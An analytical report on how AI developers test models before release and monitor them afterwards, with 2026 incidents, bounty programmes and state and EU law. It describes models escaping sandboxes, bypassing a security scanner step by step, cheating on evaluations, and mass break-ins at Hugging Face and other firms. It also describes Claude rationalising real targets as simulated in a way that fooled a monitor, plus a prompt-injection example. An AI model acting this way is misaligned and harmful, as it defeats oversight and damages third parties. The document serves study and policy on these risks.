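Even an unlimited number of replays would miss faults that no past conversation could trigger. People change what they ask when a model gains a new ability or tool, or in response to world events. OpenAI says its results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in a model's abilities.

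Determined attackers are particularly hard to test for by replay, because they adapt. Replaying a jailbreak attempt that failed against the previous model shows whether it would work on the new one, but a real attacker would read the new model's refusal and try something else. OpenAI's sample probably also contains too few attackers, because anyone planning a crime has a reason to choose one of the options it excluded. It left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, everything sent through the API, and people who don't let the company use their data.

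Because each replay covers only one reply, the method might also miss faults that build up over a long conversation, as they did with Bing's chatbot. OpenAI's preliminary experiments with several replies in a row did not meaningfully improve the results. Its error analysis also suggests that covering only one reply matters less than one might expect for the 20 faults it tracked. GPT-5.4 gave fairly similar results whether it continued its own earlier conversations or GPT-5.2's, so the earlier replies can't have made a very large difference on average. This average is less reassuring about the small number of users who talk to a chatbot for hours a day.

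For these reasons, OpenAI describes the method as an addition to red teaming, which is still needed to find rare, severe faults and faults that appear only when someone deliberately provokes them.

### How far testing now depends on earlier releases

OpenAI's pre-release testing for common faults now depends heavily on products it has already released. The test messages come from those products' users, as do many of the faults it tests for. OpenAI now routinely replays real conversations, and before launching GPT-5.5 it used recent GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate how often the new model would produce forbidden content. It can check such a forecast only by releasing the model.

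This is good evidence that deployment can improve later tests, but a weak argument for releasing the next model sooner. The WildChat conversations were about two years old and came from much less capable models, yet using them raised the average error only from 1.75 to 2.44. A company that already has millions of conversations could delay its next release by several months and still have useful test material, at least for a chatbot. Agents may be different, since their tools and tasks change faster.

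Replaying conversations is harder for companies without many users, and for any company releasing the first product of a new kind. They can start with public conversations, or with their own employees' work, as OpenAI did for coding agents. A limited release can then supply conversations from outsiders before the general release. A few hundred thousand messages would be enough to measure common faults, although early users may not resemble later ones.

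The method could also weaken red teaming indirectly. Once a company has built the software, replaying takes much less manual work than writing new tests, and it produces a rate for every fault on the list. As with the A/B test in April 2025, a reassuring number could outweigh testers' doubts in a launch meeting, even for a fault that the method measures badly.

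## Failures in internal use and in testing, before any public release

Replaying ordinary conversations reveals little about how a model behaves when it works alone for hours. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to such a model and learned how it can fail. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It could work on a problem for a very long time, and it kept going when it ran into a security barrier.

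In its account of 20 July 2026, OpenAI describes having the model try to beat a public record for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The company told it to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model instead followed the benchmark's rules, under which results go on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up when faced with the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. This one spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then published its method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

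In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model got around the scanner in a series of steps that each looked acceptable, and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough.

Persistence alone can make a rare failure likely. Suppose each attempt to leave a sandbox has a 1% chance of success. A model that stops after three attempts gets out about 3% of the time, while an equally skilful model that makes 200 attempts gets out about 87% of the time. A safety test that ends after ten attempts would reveal the problem in fewer than one run in ten.

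This supports OpenAI's explanation that its safety evaluations, designed for shorter tasks, had missed these failures. But the GitHub case happened during an internal evaluation, so it doesn't show that only everyday use by employees could have revealed the flaw. An hour of testing was enough to reveal it once someone gave the model a long task with a real obstacle.

### A repair with few numbers

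OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new adversarial evaluations. It also found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained it to improve. A new monitor follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This makes false alarms easy to dismiss, but a user who wants the task finished isn't an ideal judge of whether the model has gone too far.

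OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier cases with the new safeguards switched on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other machines belonging to its user and tried and failed to get into colleagues' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command timed out, and the safeguards seem to have played little part in that.

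OpenAI restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published the account. The account doesn't report how many employees used the model, how long the pause lasted, how many cases OpenAI replayed, what share the safeguards caught or how often they interrupted harmless work. Without the number of sessions, readers can't estimate how common serious circumvention could still be. If staff had run 300 long sessions without a serious failure, the rule of three would still allow a true rate of 1%. The model also doesn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour when a case is replayed, so a replay in which nothing goes wrong may just be luck.

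OpenAI also gives no figures to support the most useful claim in its account, that better results on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in use.

### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

A day later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a much worse failure. During a test of their hacking ability, several of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had left the new safeguards for long-running models off because the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them.

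The models were looking for the answers to the test, which had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that those 198 tasks, 22% of the test, made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed on an improvised message board. The break-in didn't raise their scores. Most of the models had already found an answer by cheating, but wrongly expected the grader to check how they had got it.

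METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 700 agents, each a separate running copy of a model, attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board.

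OpenAI had some warning in late May, when one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders handling it didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. They had the affected software rebuilt, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't trigger an alert until 19 July.

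Accounts differ on whether OpenAI or Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity. But Hugging Face, the victim, publicly announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before the alert from OpenAI, which was running the test.

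### Claude's four break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. In September, Anthropic added an incident from January 2026 that its first search had missed.

All of these incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

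| Model | Runs | Response to signs that the target was real | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Anthropic hadn't yet studied it in depth | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Assumed the real company was part of the exercise and continued | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Argued that it was still in a simulation and continued | Malicious software ran on 15 real systems, and the model entered a security company's database |
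| Internal research model | 1 | Eventually recognised that the target was real and stopped | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |

Meta and Google have also confirmed break-ins by their models during tests. CNN reports Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reports Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

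The failures occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, which is rare enough to escape casual checking. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after testing. A 1% sample of these runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. When Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations in July, neither had detected the intrusion.

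Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends. It based this on Claude's written reasoning, in which the model repeatedly described its targets as simulated. Later, researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but usually continued the attack, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If Anthropic had continued to accept the model's explanation, it might have fixed the network settings without addressing the model's behaviour.

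The same reasoning can mislead automated monitors. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument about a simulation was persuasive. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Anthropic's pre-release audits hadn't warned of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but it has now built one. In that exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but the remaining 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly in this case, that the situation was simulated.

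### How a test can do more damage than the product

Only the testers read the dangerous text that a red team gets from a chatbot, but if a tester gives an agent tools to attack computers and containment fails, the agent can hurt people who have no connection with the test.

Such a test can be riskier than the released product because developers switch off safeguards for it. Anthropic found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. Testers also instruct the model to break into something, which few customers do, and they repeat the test many times. At one break-in per 23,500 runs, a developer that did 100,000 runs would expect about four break-ins.

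Impossible tasks make this worse. Most of the tasks OpenAI's models discussed were ones they had never solved, and several of Claude's attacks began when it couldn't reach its intended target. A model that has learned to cheat in training may be especially likely to look for a way out. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 training environments where earlier models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked third parties. None of the publicly available Claude models that Anthropic tested in the same simulations behaved as badly. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause.

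Sealing tests off completely would make them safer but less realistic, and models often recognise unrealistic tests. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in the July test in which the model attacked real people. Telling a model that it's in a simulation is also risky, because the model can then dismiss evidence of real harm. Anthropic now wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment.

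Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after the incidents, then resumed them with new conditions for testers who get models with reduced safeguards. Testers should normally cut off the internet and check the sandbox before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, and monitor runs as they happen. These precautions are sensible, since the failures showed that a single barrier isn't enough. But they make testing more expensive, which may exclude small independent groups.

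Abandoning these tests would be a poor response, because developers would then have to guess how well a new model can hack or find out from attackers after release.

### METR's argument that launch tests come too late

Eighteen months before these incidents, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised the industry's focus on testing models just before launch. It argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys because they mainly endanger the people who buy them.

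METR describes three ways a model could cause harm before its public release. Thieves could steal its weights. Employees could secretly misuse it. Or the model could pursue unintended goals, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers, perhaps during training. Testing at launch would do little to prevent theft, and would come too late to prevent misuse or misbehaviour inside the company.

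METR adds that training is harder to reverse than use. A company can end the risks of public access by withdrawing the model, and those of internal use by stopping that use. But someone could still steal the weights as long as the company keeps them without strong security.

METR therefore wants companies to forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, and to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also recommends securing the weights, monitoring internal use, disclosing how the company makes decisions about risk, and protecting whistleblowers much better. METR still thinks tests before public release are probably necessary, but not sufficient.

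The events of 2026 strongly support the part of the argument about unintended behaviour. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a test timed to its launch would never have happened. The incidents provide much less evidence about theft or misuse by employees, since neither was involved.

The break-ins also complicate METR's advice to test earlier, because they happened during tests of dangerous abilities, which are the tests METR wants companies to do sooner. Earlier testing is safer only if secure containment and monitoring are already in place. METR's own comparison with research on dangerous pathogens supports this, because laboratories need strong security before they start those experiments.

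### Safeguards from training to release

OpenAI's practice has moved much closer to METR's position. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring hadn't covered all the training and test runs in which models used tools, and extended it to all such runs with its more capable models. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation, though OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration.

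OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers research, use by employees and release to the public. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. During research, models train in sandboxes without live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its own models try to break out of them. Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions.

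The speed of the response has probably improved most. In August, OpenAI described a system that aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false before they were expected to pause the work. Together these steps could take an hour, about as long as Claude's malicious software was publicly available before it had run on 15 systems. By November, OpenAI's system automatically paused the work if a research model reached the internet. The company could also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

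OpenAI doesn't claim that its sandboxes are unbreakable, and its new monitoring has caught at least one more sandbox failure. In September, the monitoring detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

OpenAI has also begun to disclose more incidents from inside the company. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the earliest dated from the previous October. In some, models had uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. The company promised to report straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties, which outsiders most need to hear about, will generally take longer.

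Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company itself. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones in depth. As a start, METR has access to incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Careful release or an experiment on outsiders?

OpenAI presents its long-running model as a success for iterative deployment. The company gave a small group access, noticed the failures, suspended access, and restored it only after improving the model and its safeguards. This account is fair, and the process was sensible. The known damage was small, and a general release of the same model would have exposed far more people to its failures.

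*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the state's claim that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The attorney general also argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' experiments. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is alarming, but it's hard to judge without knowing how many of those cases affected anyone outside the company.

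California calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI couldn't have predicted the exact route, which involved flaws that nobody knew about, but it could have known that containment was failing, because one of its teams had seen agents on the internet in May. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company's incidents resulted partly from models improving faster than it expected and partly from things it could have done better internally. California has the stronger case on the July tests, because OpenAI resumed them without connecting the earlier warning to the outage.

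Consent is also a much bigger problem for outsiders than for staff. Employees at an AI company can know that they are using an experimental model. Nobody sought consent from Hugging Face, from the owners of the 15 systems that ran Claude's software, or from the company whose records Claude deleted. Hugging Face's staff had to contain and investigate the intrusion before they knew whose models were responsible.

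OpenAI argues for small releases on the assumption that fewer users means less exposure. This is true of a chatbot, where giving 200 employees access means roughly 200 people might read a bad answer, but a single session of an agent on the internet can reach millions of computers. A release of such an agent is small only if the developer also limits what it can connect to. Under OpenAI's November rules, employees can use a model with access to the internet and company systems once it has passed the required tests, so people outside the company still depend on the monitors to catch what those tests miss.

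## How flaws found after release get back to developers

Developers can learn about flaws in a released model from monitors, but also from users who complain, hackers who report flaws for rewards, and researchers who email them. Some laws now also require companies to report the worst incidents. A report helps only if it reaches the right company, which then has to reproduce the flaw, fix it and test the fix.

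To compare the channels, suppose an AI assistant that reads its user's email sometimes obeys instructions hidden in a stranger's message and sends the stranger private files. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. If it works in one attempt out of ten and criminals send 1,000 such messages on the first day, they get files from about 100 people.

### What users and monitors notice

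Ratings are a poor way to detect this flaw, because the assistant still summarises the inbox correctly and the victim may well give it a thumbs-up. Suppose one victim in 20 notices the theft and one in ten of those complains to the developer. Each theft then has a 0.5% chance of producing a complaint, and 100 thefts have only a 39% chance of producing even one. Only the developer sees all ratings and complaints, so outsiders mostly learn about flaws that users post online.

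A complaint can also lack the details developers need to fix the flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user accessed the model, for example through a website or another company's product. Most of the reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

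Automated monitoring doesn't depend on reports from victims, but rare events are hard to pick out. Suppose 100 of ten million daily sessions involve theft, and a monitor flags 99% of the thefts and 0.1% of the harmless sessions. Each day it produces 99 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Staff who read 500 of the alerts at random will find about five thefts. That is enough to discover the flaw if they recognise what the five have in common, but about 95 victims remain unidentified. This also requires someone to have already set up the monitor to detect this kind of theft.

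The results of monitoring also stay with the developer. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, suggests that developers watch aspects of a model that outsiders can't see, such as hidden chains of thought. It also suggests watching public forums, software repositories and known malware, where criminals might share a trick that the developer wouldn't find in its own logs. Signatories must monitor their models inside their own products. If another company built the email assistant, the model's developer may depend on that company to notice the thefts.

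### What bug bounties pay for

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that covers hijacked agents, but only if the hijacking works at least half the time. The email flaw works one time in ten, so it doesn't meet that threshold, although a researcher could argue for a reward under a broader clause about plausible and material harm. The threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but it is a bad measure of danger because criminals can send as many messages as they like.

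OpenAI's public bug bounty programme for abuse and safety risks does not cover jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of some jailbreaks through private programmes, which focus on biological weapons. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists the public programme's top reward.

| Programme | What it pays for | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
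| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Anyone can apply |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for a set of biology questions | $50,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that get detailed answers about biological threats | $35,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement |

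OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) began as a short contest, offering $25,000 for the first prompt to get answers to all five questions without triggering moderation. Paying the full reward only once gives other people less reason to submit a different jailbreak, though OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward.

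Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives participants free access to the model and filters that customers are using. This avoids a weakness of the public bounty before Fable 5, in which people attacked a substitute model. Anthropic also uses the participants' attacks to check whether its monitoring detects them. It offered at most $15,000 in 2024 and has since raised the maximum. The increase could mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find or that Anthropic is willing to pay more for them.

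Neither OpenAI's announcements nor Anthropic's programme page reports how many jailbreaks were submitted, how much the companies have paid or how long fixes took. Readers therefore can't judge from these sources whether the current bounties work, although Anthropic has published bounty results elsewhere, including in Fable 5's system card.

Anthropic's participants can't describe a jailbreak publicly without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Secrecy makes sense before the fix, and some secrecy may make sense afterwards, because a variation of the attack could still work. But it also means that other developers whose products have the same weakness don't get a warning, and outside researchers can't check the fix.

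Checking a repair can take many attempts. If the email assistant's developer changes something and the attack then fails 30 times in a row, the change has probably helped, because an unrepaired assistant would pass that test only about 4% of the time. But showing that the attack now works less than once in a thousand attempts takes about 3,000 consecutive failures, by the rule of three.

### Reports from independent researchers

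Suppose a university researcher finds that the email flaw affects assistants from four companies. Each company has its own form, definitions and publication rules. In the survey by Longpre and colleagues, the forms ranged from seven fields to 53. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Reporting instructions also go out of date. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) closed its vulnerability disclosure programme to new reports and sent people to its bug bounty instead.

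A busy researcher may therefore tell one company and stop. The survey found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models plausibly have the same flaw. Three companies would then keep selling a vulnerable assistant although somebody had already found the flaw.

Shayne Longpre, the survey's first author, had criticised this fragmented system in a March 2025 paper with other researchers, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. A three-part remedy has since emerged: a standard flaw report, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and a way to warn every developer whose product has the same flaw. Majumdar and colleagues recommended all three in July 2025. They proposed coordination centres, like those for ordinary software, where organisations would subscribe to tags. Meta might follow the tag for its Llama 3.3 model, while a government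 agency might follow every report about cybersecurity.

FLARE-AI turns the first and third parts into software. Following the 2025 paper, it accepts reports of any kind of flaw, whether or not the flaw has hurt someone. The person reporting a flaw first states whether it has caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves sexual images of children. In the last case, the software directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Other reports require six answers, and people can give up to 30 if they want to add detail. They can then download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases, and the software suggests recipients based on the models named.

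The designers worked with organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates software repairs. Several of these organisations have committed to connecting their systems to the form. This is progress towards adoption, but there is no evidence yet that the form leads more people to report flaws or developers to fix them sooner. In the trials so far, security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they already knew about. These trials mainly revealed confusing terms and missing options.

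Warning everyone also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a flaw before it is repaired, telling 30 recipients instead of one raises the chance of a leak from 1% to about 26%. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that attackers would value such reports. Their form stores nothing centrally and lets the researcher choose the recipients, which reduces the risk but doesn't control what recipients do. When criminals are already using the flaw, as in the email example, secrecy protects very little, so a broad warning is clearly better. If only one researcher knows about the flaw, telling the affected developers first would be safer.

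Legal protection has made less progress. Testing can break a company's terms of use, so a researcher risks losing their account or facing a lawsuit. Signatories to the EU code promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service or using their findings to make threats. Signatories may delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days, except when publishing would be unusually dangerous. This is much better for researchers than a bounty's open-ended secrecy. But the protection is written for evaluators who were given access under the company's own published criteria, and someone who finds a flaw by chance as an ordinary customer may not qualify.

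### Public red-teaming events

Public red-teaming events bring in people who would not apply to a bounty programme. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three of these events. In their account, organisers of red teaming for generative AI usually assemble a group of "critical thinkers", give them access to a system and invite them to make it misbehave. Someone then analyses the results to help fix the system and test later ones.

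Most of the public's contribution comes in the third step, so what happens to the findings depends on whoever analyzes them. The researchers also found an imbalance of power, because the public tests systems that companies have already built and has no direct say in how they build them. Participants at an event might find that the email assistant leaks files, but by then the company has decided to let it read strangers' messages and send attachments without asking. A participant at an earlier stage could have questioned that decision.

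Singh and colleagues still see value in the events as public education, because people learn how these systems fail by using them. They want developers to start from people's everyday experiences of harm and address those harms early in development. Their interviews and observations are good evidence of how red teaming works in practice, but they can't show how often a finding from an event leads to a fix.

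### What the law requires before and after release

California, New York and the EU each combine duties before release with duties after it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul thought the original was too broad and not specific enough. The details below come from the New York State Assembly's version of the amendment.

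| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before or at release | Publish a safety framework and summaries of the risk assessments made under it | The same, with a framework that goes into detail | Complete a full risk assessment, including model evaluations, and report it to the EU's AI Office |
| Condition for release | The company follows its own framework | The company follows its own framework | The risks are acceptable under criteria the company has set and justified |
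| After release | Report critical safety incidents | Report critical safety incidents | Monitor the model, give outside evaluators free access and report serious incidents |
| Deadline for the first incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Both states also require a report to a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must send the states summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

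New York's reporting deadline is 12 days shorter than California's, but neither period starts until the company knows about the problem. OpenAI's agents had been back on the internet for at least 11 days before the Hugging Face alert. Better monitoring could therefore get the news to officials about as much sooner as a shorter deadline would.

The definition of an incident matters even more. In both states, a critical safety incident means one of four things:

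- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. The stolen email files fall far short of that. A single suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot wouldn't count either, unless the developer had lost control of the model. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents' conduct met the test for deception.

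The EU code covers much more. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. They have 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. They must report even when they only think it reasonably likely that their model was involved. The email thefts could well qualify as a breach or a violation of privacy rights. The company must send a final report within 60 days of resolving an incident, analysing the root cause and including any related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses.

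Separate EU rules cover incidents with "high-risk" AI systems, and the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on those rules does not cover the reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models. A company that builds a high-risk product on another developer's model may therefore have to report an incident under one set of rules while the developer reports it under the other.

Incident reports in California and New York are exempt from public records laws. Officials can share them with other parts of government, but neither state's law sets up a way to warn other developers. The public will get anonymised annual summaries. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists that state's first summary as due on 1 January 2027, and New York's summaries begin a year later. Some secrecy is sensible, since attackers could use a detailed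 report to repeat an incident, but a confidential alert to companies with similar models would reveal much less.

### Can monitoring replace testing under these laws?

All three sets of rules require companies to meet their duties both before and after release. A company that promises to report incidents promptly must still publish its assessments, and good test results don't excuse it from reporting an incident. The duties in both state laws also apply in addition to those under any other law. One exception lets a company follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if officials find the federal rule at least roughly as strict, but the company must still report incidents.

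The state laws still leave companies free to decide how to balance testing before release with monitoring afterward. Neither law specifies which tests to run, how long they must last or what result should stop a launch. A company could write a framework with brief tests and extensive monitoring, and comply by following it. If it breaks its own framework, California can seek up to $1 million per violation and New York up to $3 million for repeat violations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's original limits were ten times higher. Such fines may not deter a company with billions in revenue, and a company that expects enforcement has a reason to promise less in its framework.

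The laws also don't stop developers from replacing pre-release testing with post-release monitoring for risks outside the laws' definitions. Neither state lists mass persuasion as a catastrophic risk, so OpenAI's 2025 decision to rely on monitoring and terms of service for it would probably be lawful in both.

The EU code gives companies less discretion. It requires them to do open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and to use information from monitoring and incidents when they assess a model. If the risks stop being acceptable, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, as necessary, and then assess it again. These rules come closest to making pre-release testing and post-release monitoring improve each other. A company can also reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, which saves time when a new model differs little from the last. After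 a sudden jump in ability, however, a company could rely on old results without noticing that they no longer apply.

### Models that anyone can download

Withdrawal doesn't work for an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. As with GPT-2, the developer can't recall the copies or see how people use them, so it gets no ratings or monitoring data.

Suppose the email flaw is in an open-weight model that 1,000 companies have built into their assistants. The developer publishes a repaired version, and each month half the remaining companies adopt it. After six months, about 16 still have the flaw. The repair spreads slowly but is useful, because the companies want to protect their customers. But if the flaw is in the safeguards against misuse, someone who downloaded the model to design a weapon or write malicious software has no reason to install the repair.

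Independent researchers can test an open-weight model without asking for access or risking a ban from the developer's service. They can also examine its internal workings and publish their own fixes. A shared reporting system with tags could warn the companies that use the model as well as its developer. But many of those companies will have retrained it, so a flaw may remain in only some versions. Longpre and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

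California and New York count publishing a model's weights as deployment, so the same duties apply and no extra tests are required. The European Commission's code goes further by requiring safeguards that suit the way a company releases its model and can withstand attacks such as retraining. One of its suggestions is to hold back the weights at first. The developer could offer the model on its own servers for a few months, collect reports from users and researchers, and fix the flaws they find while it still controls every copy.
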